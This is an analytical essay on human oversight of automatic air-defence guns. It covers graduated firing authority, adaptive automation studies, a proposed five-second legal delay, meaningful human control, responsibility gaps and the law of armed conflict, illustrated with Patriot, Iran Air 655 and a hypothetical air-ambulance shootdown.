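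Under graduated authority, the machine calculates that the operator would need 40 s to make all ten decisions, so it starts firing on the seven clear threats at once while the operator examines the three doubtful drones. The operator takes 12 of the 20 s available. The gun finishes the seven after 14 s and the other three just as time runs out.

The operator's veto over the seven is almost useless, because the gun has destroyed six of them by the time the operator is free. The operator could instead spend the first 4 s checking the seven as a group. But if the gun waited for that check, it would have only 16 s left, enough to destroy eight drones, and two would get through. The commander has to decide beforehand whether the check is worth letting two drones through. The answer is not obvious, because even if the chance of being wrong about each of the seven is small, the chance of being wrong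 about at least one is larger.

### Research on automation that shifts

Engineers have long described automation in levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree on a ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer acts if a person approves, at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 10 it ignores the person. A gun can therefore track objects at level 10 but choose targets at level 5. The model also treats automation as changing people's work, not merely replacing it.

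*Adaptive automation* changes the level of automation while people are working. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, developed a version for warships. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, explains that the operator and the machine each keep their own view of every track, and the software compares the two. At the lowest of four levels, the operator can look up the machine's view. At the second, the machine points out disagreements. At the third, it acts but alerts the operator, who can intervene. At the fourth, it takes over the task.

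The level rises when time is short or the operator has too much work. The system measures time by distance. For example, the machine can step in if a hostile missile reaches a certain range and the crew have not engaged it. The system estimates workload from the number and difficulty of the tracks and from how the operator is performing. Operators do not have to request help, because someone who is already overloaded would probably neglect to ask.

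The workload model assumes that people should be busy no more than 70 to 80% of the time. This fits the queueing example, in which an operator busy 90% of the time missed many deadlines. If the operator is busy 75% of the time and each decision takes 4 s, the same formula gives an average wait of 6 s before the operator starts on a new drone. The operator then finishes the decision after an average of 10 s, half the time available.

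One of the Dutch measures would be risky on a weapon because it treats growing disagreement between the operator and the machine as a sign that the operator is struggling, when the machine may be wrong. Such a system might have classified a Patriot operator who doubted that the Tornado was a missile as overloaded, and given the machine more authority. If there is time, disagreement about a target's identity should make the machine hold fire or ask the operator.

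Tests of adaptive automation have been encouraging but small. In one experiment, 18 students managed simulated radar screens with 9, 19 or 34 tracks, and they rated their workload higher as the number and difficulty of the tracks increased. In another, four officers and four assistants from the Dutch navy worked through 20-minute scenarios in a simulated command centre. They performed clearly better with adaptive automation, though they reported no difference in workload or trust. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* (2010), which appears to cover the same trial, reports an efficiency gain of 60% overall and 65% in the more complex scenarios, with no negative side effects. Greater efficiency does not show that the crews would have shot at fewer friendly aircraft.

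In 2009 Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser had people supervise several uncrewed vehicles in a simulation. Some had no help recognising targets, some had constant help, and some had adaptive help, which they received only when they began to overlook changes on a map. Both kinds of help improved people's awareness of the situation and reduced their workload, but adaptive help reduced workload more and did more to help them notice changes.

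The newest study supports varying authority, but its only evidence is expert opinion. Van Tuijn and colleagues showed two naval experts two levels of automation in a scenario that became more urgent, and neither level was clearly better throughout. Two other experts assessed a mixture of the two levels and favoured it, but the study did not measure whether crews performed better with it.

None of these studies tested a weapon that changed its firing authority according to its certainty about each target. Jamieson and Skraaning also give a reason not to extrapolate, writing that models from human factors research had been of little use in predicting performance in twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control. An armed force would therefore have to test its own grid with its own crews, including cases where the machine is highly certain but wrong.

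### A fixed delay of five seconds

The main alternative to graduated authority is a rule that always gives people the same minimum time. In 2026 Jacqueline Viteznik of ARI, a US advocacy group, proposed that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the shot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to write this delay into law. Commanders could waive it when a mission required, but Congress would have to be notified.

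The delay would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or platforms, such as vehicles and aircraft. It would not apply to active protection systems, C-RAM or "other inbound intercepts", where Viteznik argues that physics sets the time available.

This rule has two advantages over a grid. An auditor can check a five-second gap in a log without knowing whether the machine's scores were calibrated. The rule also makes human approval the default, so anyone who wants to remove the person has to justify doing so.

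The evidence for the number itself is weaker. Viteznik combines the three- and seven-second marks from driving studies with a limit of ten seconds, at which waiting has real disadvantages. Lu and colleagues ran a pilot for their 2017 experiment in which seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over a car. The shortest time was 3 seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. In the main experiment, people's memory of which lane each car was in stopped improving after 3 seconds, though distances and speeds took longer. The task required them to reconstruct the scene but not to decide what to do.

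The video study by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) better supports a figure of five seconds, because participants did nearly as well with a 3-second look and about 2 seconds to choose as they did with a longer look.

The ten-second figure measures how far a display lagged behind events, not how long anyone waited. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, had 24 people play a soldier who used a map of friendly positions to decide whom to shoot. When the map ran 10 s behind, they shot at more friends, even if they knew about the lag. The researchers called the length of the lag "somewhat arbitrary". Their result is a good reason to keep displays up to date, but it is not evidence about a pause during which the display stays current.

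Viteznik also cites the Tornado but concedes that the case does not prove the proposed five-second minimum would have saved it. By the British inquiry's estimate, the crew already had roughly twelve times that long. ARI's figure of less than ten seconds would not help the argument much either, because ARI contends that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation, which makes five seconds look too short.

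Five seconds is therefore a reasonable policy choice for a simple decision by an attentive operator, but the research could equally justify four seconds for a prepared operator or eight for an unprepared one. Claims Journal (2017), reporting on Eriksson and Stanton's study of drivers, notes that designers need to accommodate the full range of response times, not just the average. The grid's boundaries need to accommodate that range too.

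A delay for each shot also does not guarantee enough time for each decision. If a machine recommends ten shots at once and the delays run simultaneously, the operator has half a second per target. If the delays run one after another, the last shot has to wait 50 s. A law would have to specify which arrangement it required, and the second would be too slow against the ten drones.

### Whether the exclusion can stay narrow

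The exclusion is easy to defend for Trophy, because a rocket at 300 m/s covers 1.5 km in five seconds, far more than the distance at which a tank usually has to stop it. "Other inbound intercepts" is a much broader category. A long-range battery might have 80 s to judge a single ballistic missile, and an operator might have 20 s for a single drone. Both targets are inbound, but a person could have time to decide in either case. A small attack drone is also hard to classify, because it is both a platform and a munition.

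The exclusion would also have covered the shots that best illustrate the need for human judgement. Patriot fired at the Tornado and the F/A-18 after classifying both aircraft as inbound munitions. A rule that exempts a weapon based on the weapon's own classification of its target gives people no extra time when that classification is wrong.

A narrower exclusion would let the machine skip the five-second delay only in engagements where waiting would make interception impossible, and would require it to record the calculation. The machine would wait before firing at a single drone detected at 1 km, but not at one that appeared from behind a building at 250 m. Commanders would still need an exception for saturation attacks, limited to the objects for which the operator had no time.

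This makes the fixed delay similar to the grid's time bands, and a legislature could combine the two. The law would guarantee a minimum time whenever the attack allows it, and commanders would use certainty to decide what happens when the attack leaves too little time.

### Confusion, lost practice and known thresholds

A machine whose authority keeps changing can confuse its operator. Van Tuijn and colleagues list this among the disadvantages of their own design, and the Patriot that shot down the F/A-18 shows that such confusion can kill. Ten high-certainty drones that start 20 s away could change status 20 times in total, because each one crosses the boundaries at 10 s and 3 s. In simulator experiments with 120 people, workload also stayed higher for a while after a task had passed between the person and the machine.

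Designers can reduce the number of changes. The machine could switch all similar tracks together and leave a track's status alone while the operator is examining it, at least until the final seconds. It could also warn the operator before taking over. Cowen and Williams recommend "graceful degradation", in which the machine warns people that it is compensating for a problem before it reaches the point of sudden failure. Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe an assistant for helicopter crews that accounts for their upcoming tasks as well as their current workload. A similar system on a ship could shift work when a raid first appears on long-range radar, which would be less abrupt than shifting it in the last ten seconds.

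If crews still get confused in tests, a fixed mode is safer. They may make better use of a gun that always requires their approval to fire at drones than of a more sophisticated one whose behavior they cannot predict.

Graduated authority also takes the easy cases away from the operator, a problem Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She also found it ironic that designers install a system because it does the job better than the operator, then expect the operator to monitor it. Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

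Operators could lose much of their practice. If the machine handles seven tracks in ten, an operator who would have made 1,000 decisions in a year of exercises makes only 300, all of them difficult. The operator then has less chance to learn what an ordinary attack looks like, which makes it harder to recognize an unusual one.

The solution is to return some easy cases to the crew when there is time, which is a good reason for the machine to request the crew's decision on a single clear threat more than 10 s away. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy returned an automated monitoring task to people for ten minutes, and afterwards the participants caught more of the automation's failures. Crews could get the same kind of practice in simulators, where a wrong decision harms nobody and they can find out at once whether they were right.

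An enemy who learns the thresholds may also be able to exploit them. ARI warns that adversaries can manipulate an autonomous system whose behaviour they can predict. Any fixed rule has this problem, including a five-second delay, which an enemy could read in the statute. The grid's percentages and times can stay secret, differ between sites and change after an attack. But its general structure should be open to legislators and civil aviation authorities, who need to know which kinds of object the machine may fire at without approval.

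Secrecy may fail, so the system should never let the certainty score override the engagement limits. An enemy who raised or lowered the score could then still cause a wrong shot or a missed threat within those limits, but could not make the gun fire into a closed sector.

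## Who answers for a shot that nobody approved

When a gun fires by itself, nobody has approved that particular shot. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that if it kills the wrong people, nobody will be responsible. They call this a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

### Control and judgment

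The usual remedy is to demand *meaningful human control*, which roughly means that people understand a weapon and influence what it does well enough for its effects to count as their own. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013 and applied it to "individual attacks". States have never agreed on a definition. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) compares proposals from four organisations, three of which require that a person be able to intervene. Trophy does not meet that requirement once a rocket is in the air. The fourth proposal, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. A tank crew could meet all these conditions before an attack.

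The US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than control, which is a relation between a person and what happens. A commander can think hard before switching a gun to automatic and still have little influence over what it hits. A crew can also have tight control through well-chosen limits that they never thought about, because somebody else set them.

The United States has repeatedly rejected the word "control" in international talks. According to DiNapoli, an Army lawyer who wants the Pentagon to adopt the word, American diplomats have sometimes taken it to mean manual control. The 2023 revision of the directive kept "appropriate levels of human judgment", which CNAS (2023) describes as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for missing a chance to make the directive clearer. The Arms Control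 Association reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would also require commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". This would make them answerable without ensuring that they know what the weapon will do.

### Two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions, and a system must meet both.

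Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. A commander has reason to shoot down enemy missiles and to spare friendly jets. A gun tracks those reasons if it fires at a missile and would have held fire had the object been a friendly jet. A record of correct shots does not prove that a gun meets the condition, because a gun that fires at everything also has a perfect record as long as only missiles arrive. Patriot failed the condition in 2003, when its computer labelled a friendly jet as a missile.

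People can also meet the condition by changing the weapon's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Similarly, stopping flights at an airport during a rocket attack keeps airliners away from a gun that cannot reliably recognise them.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system can understand both what it may do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is responsible for choosing to drink. Likewise, a tank crew cannot stop Trophy's slugs but can be responsible for switching Trophy on in a crowded street.

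The same person must have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. Suppose the programmers know a gun's weaknesses but assume commanders will allow for them, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the gun. Nobody then meets the full condition, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that such a case leaves a responsibility gap.

### The argument against live approval

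Wood (2026) uses four premises in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* to argue that people can have meaningful control over a weapon even when nobody can supervise or stop it.

1. Machines do not decide anything. They carry out processes that people set in motion, so what matters is whether a shot follows from a person's choice.
2. People already control weapons that act after leaving their hands, such as long-range shells and anti-tank mines. If control required a person to oversee every strike, these would be unacceptable, and so would most active protection systems.
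3. People can narrow what a weapon may do before they use it, through its hardware, the time and place of use, and the target criteria. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that cannot tell tanks from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are at home.
4. The people who set these limits understand the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood accepts that without this competence they do not have meaningful control.

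If all four conditions hold, the shot carries out a person's choice in a foreseeable way, and nobody needs to approve it live. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Control requires a person only in the policy loop.

Wood also distinguishes *will-extending* systems, which carry out what a person has already decided, from *will-offloading* systems, which lead people to adopt the machine's judgment in place of their own. The main example of offloading is software that recommends targets to an analyst. By this standard, the Patriot crew who approved the shot at the Tornado because of the label on their screen may have had less control than a tank crew whose Trophy fires without their approval.

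A tightly bounded defence fits the will-extending type well. The tank crew want to destroy any rocket that is about to hit them, they can say so in advance, and the launcher does almost nothing else. But the classification also depends on the users. A commander who loads the manufacturer's default settings without reading them has offloaded the decision before the attack starts.

Wood disputes the tracking condition as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply it to weapons. A thermostat cannot detect that a sick visitor needs a warm office, but its owner still controls it. The disagreement is smaller for bounded defences. The owner can turn up the heating before the visitor arrives, and a commander can close a sector before an airliner enters it. On either account, people must ensure that the machine faces only situations it can handle.

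The argument is persuasive for Trophy, but it identifies someone to hold responsible without showing that the weapon is safe to use. Wood holds that even someone who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it with gross negligence. Wood acknowledges that the argument is not necessarily a case in favour of such weapons.

Wood also applies the argument to an attacking weapon, one sent to destroy every armoured vehicle in a map square, so the argument alone does not justify separate rules for defensive weapons. They are justified because people can more easily foresee what a weapon will do when it fires close to what it protects, for a short time, at objects that few other things in the sky resemble.

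### When foresight fails

The fourth premise is the weakest. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It appeared to work without error, but it was relying on the background, because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. A commander who allows automatic fire at rockets may similarly not know which features the classifier uses to recognise a rocket.

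DiNapoli replies that people can understand a system through testing even if they cannot explain its inner workings, as Kepler described the motion of the planets long before Newton explained it. This is a fair answer for ordinary air traffic, but an enemy will change its drones to mislead a classifier, so earlier tests may not show how the classifier will perform in combat.

Wood would exclude weapons that keep learning in the field. This removes one source of surprise, and fixed limits on direction and range contain the harm from other surprises. These measures may not be enough in crowded airspace. If airliners regularly cross the line of fire and nobody can say how the classifier would treat an airliner in distress, the people who set the limits cannot foresee the result, and Wood's argument no longer supports firing without approval.

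### Whether defences lower the standard for other weapons

Bode and Watts fear that the small human role in air defence, which armed forces already treat as normal, will become the standard for other autonomous weapons.

Recent arguments for looser standards lend this some support. DiNapoli rejects the requirement that a person be able to intervene, partly because it conflicts with what states already do. The article cites a count of at least 30 countries with automated defensive systems, then applies the looser standard to drone swarms. Wood uses active protection systems to discredit a standard that would also restrict weapons that hunt for tanks. Both articles make the inference that Bode and Watts fear, though two academic articles do not show that any armed force has lowered its standards.

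The best reply is to write down the exception and the reasons for it. If a law allows automatic fire because the target is a munition seconds from impact, the manufacturer of a drone that searches for tanks cannot easily cite it as a precedent. Written exceptions can also expand, as the American one did in 2023 to cover the defence of unmanned vehicles. But legislators and critics can see and oppose a change in the text much more easily than a change in unwritten practice.

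### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the system and its builders. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

DiNapoli illustrates this with the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew, and prosecutors charged the captain with homicide, though he pleaded guilty only to dereliction of duty. Civilian investigators found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the backup mode the crew were using, another station could take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement. No one who developed or introduced the system is known to have faced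 consequences.

An operator with a three-second veto is in a similar position. The veto may prevent few mistakes, but after an accident everyone else can point out that the operator could have stopped the gun. The Army board that recommended reprimanding Patriot's tactical director in 2003 arguably did this.

Wood's argument moves responsibility from the operator to whoever set the limits, which is fairer but may only move the crumple zone. The former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how well it can comply with the law in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could deactivate it at once. Few commanders could assess all this without help. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful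 Human Control*, criticises one framework for autonomous weapons for concentrating on the operator when many other people influence the system. To avoid a crumple zone, investigators have to ask what each of those people could have known and done.

### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict places its duties on people, not weapons. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law. The rules generally apply to interception too, because the protocol counts defensive violence as an attack.

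*Distinction* means directing attacks only at military objectives. A missile in flight clearly is one. A crew who shoot down an airliner because they honestly and reasonably believe it is a missile have not deliberately attacked civilians, and would probably not be guilty of a war crime. They or their commanders may still have broken the duty to take precautions.

The rule of *proportionality* prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That includes harm from falling debris. Saving a warship is clearly a military advantage, but lawyers disagree about whether saving civilians is one. If it is not, dropping debris on a street would be easier to justify to save an ammunition depot than to save a hospital, a result the law's drafters are unlikely to have intended.

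*Precautions* include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A tank crew has no time to verify anything while a rocket is in flight, so they must take their precautions when they decide whether to switch Trophy on. With a slower target, the duty to cancel is a good legal reason to have someone watch the screen, because otherwise a mistake cannot become apparent to anyone.

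Wood notes that in law an "attack" can be a larger operation than a single strike. A commander could therefore assess a half-hour of automatic fire as a whole rather than shot by shot. This makes the law workable for fast defences, but the commander must then count all the harm expected in that half-hour, including harm to aircraft that have not yet appeared.

### A ship at sea and a building in a city

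A gun that is easy to justify on a ship can be hard to justify on a roof, because at sea debris and missed rounds usually fall into the water. The main danger there is to aircraft and nearby ships. That danger is serious, as the shooting down of Iran Air 655 showed, but a crew can reduce it by following a limited number of tracks.

In a city, even a correct shot can kill someone with falling debris. Suppose the wreckage of a drone is dangerous to anyone within a total area of 50 square metres. With 10,000 inhabitants per square kilometre, an average of 0.5 people live in that area. If one in ten is outdoors and buildings protect the rest, each interception hits 0.05 people on average, or one person for every twenty drones. If each drone would otherwise kill two people, the defence saves about forty lives for every person its debris hits. If the drones are only filming, the defence saves nobody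 and still hits one person for every twenty drones it shoots down.

The commander of the roof gun therefore needs to know both that the drone belongs to the enemy and what it is for. The gun's position also matters, because the gun is itself a military objective that may attract fire, and Additional Protocol I requires defenders to avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives in densely populated areas.

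Outside armed conflict, the rules are much stricter. Human rights law generally allows lethal force only to protect life, and international aviation law requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

### An air ambulance above the base

Suppose the crew at the base beside the airport have correctly applied the settings for a rocket warning. The gun may fire on its own at rockets and shells falling towards the base, but not at crewed aircraft.

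An air ambulance with six people on board approaches from the west. An electrical failure disables its transponder and instruments, and the pilots lose control in cloud. The aircraft starts to fall towards the base when it is 1,500 m from the gun. The computer classifies it as a rocket, so the hold on crewed aircraft does not apply. The gun fires, and everyone on board dies.

DiNapoli suggests tracing such an error to the stage that failed. If a commander gives a drone the wrong description of a target, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly responsible. If the description is right but the drone misreads it, the people who designed and tested the drone may be responsible. The gun misidentified an aircraft as a rocket, so the inquiry should start with the people who designed and tested the gun.

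The designer could have known that one electrical failure may both disable a transponder and cause a crash, removing two signs of a harmless aircraft at once. The computer had also tracked the air ambulance flying level for several minutes, which no unguided rocket does. A simple check of each track's history would have prevented the shot. A designer who never considered this check bears much of the fault, but officials do if the designer proposed it and they rejected it to save money.

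American courts are unlikely to examine who is responsible for such a shot. After a US Navy cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of the victims sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the deaths had resulted from combat.

The tester could have known that recordings of ordinary traffic contain hardly any aircraft falling out of control. A clean record on that traffic was almost no evidence of how the gun would respond to the air ambulance. Simulating such falls would have taken little effort. A tester without the time to do so could at least have written on the certificate that nobody had tested the gun against aircraft in distress.

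The commander knew that civil flights were continuing and chose automatic mode anyway. That choice may well have been right. If there was a one in ten chance of a rocket attack during the half-hour, and an attack would have killed three people without automatic fire, the expected loss without it was 0.3 lives. If the chance of an aircraft with six people on board falling towards the base was one in a million, the expected loss from automatic fire was 0.000006 lives. A commander who knew about the flaw could still reasonably have accepted that risk, but should also have arranged for the airport to telephone when an aircraft stopped responding to the airport's radar, because that would have taken almost no effort.

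The operator had about three seconds to veto the shot. At 120 m/s, the aircraft took just over eight seconds to get from 1,500 m to 500 m out, where the gun had to stop it, and the machine needed five of those seconds. The remaining time was enough only if the operator already knew what the object was. However, the operator had several minutes while an aircraft without a transponder signal crossed the screen. If the console allowed the operator to mark it as protected and standing orders required this, the operator was at fault for not doing so. If not, blaming the operator would be a clear case of the moral crumple zone.

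All four may also have acted reasonably on what they knew. Punishing one of them would then be unjust, but the government that deployed the gun would still owe the families an explanation and compensation. The law does not clearly guarantee that compensation, because Additional Protocol I requires payment only for violations. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iran Air victims under a 1996 settlement, without admitting legal liability.

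Rules for automatic defences could instead make governments pay compensation whenever such a weapon kills a civilian by mistake, without requiring proof of fault. States accepted a similar rule in the 1972 Space Liability Convention, under which a state that launches a satellite must pay for damage the satellite causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, however careful the state was.
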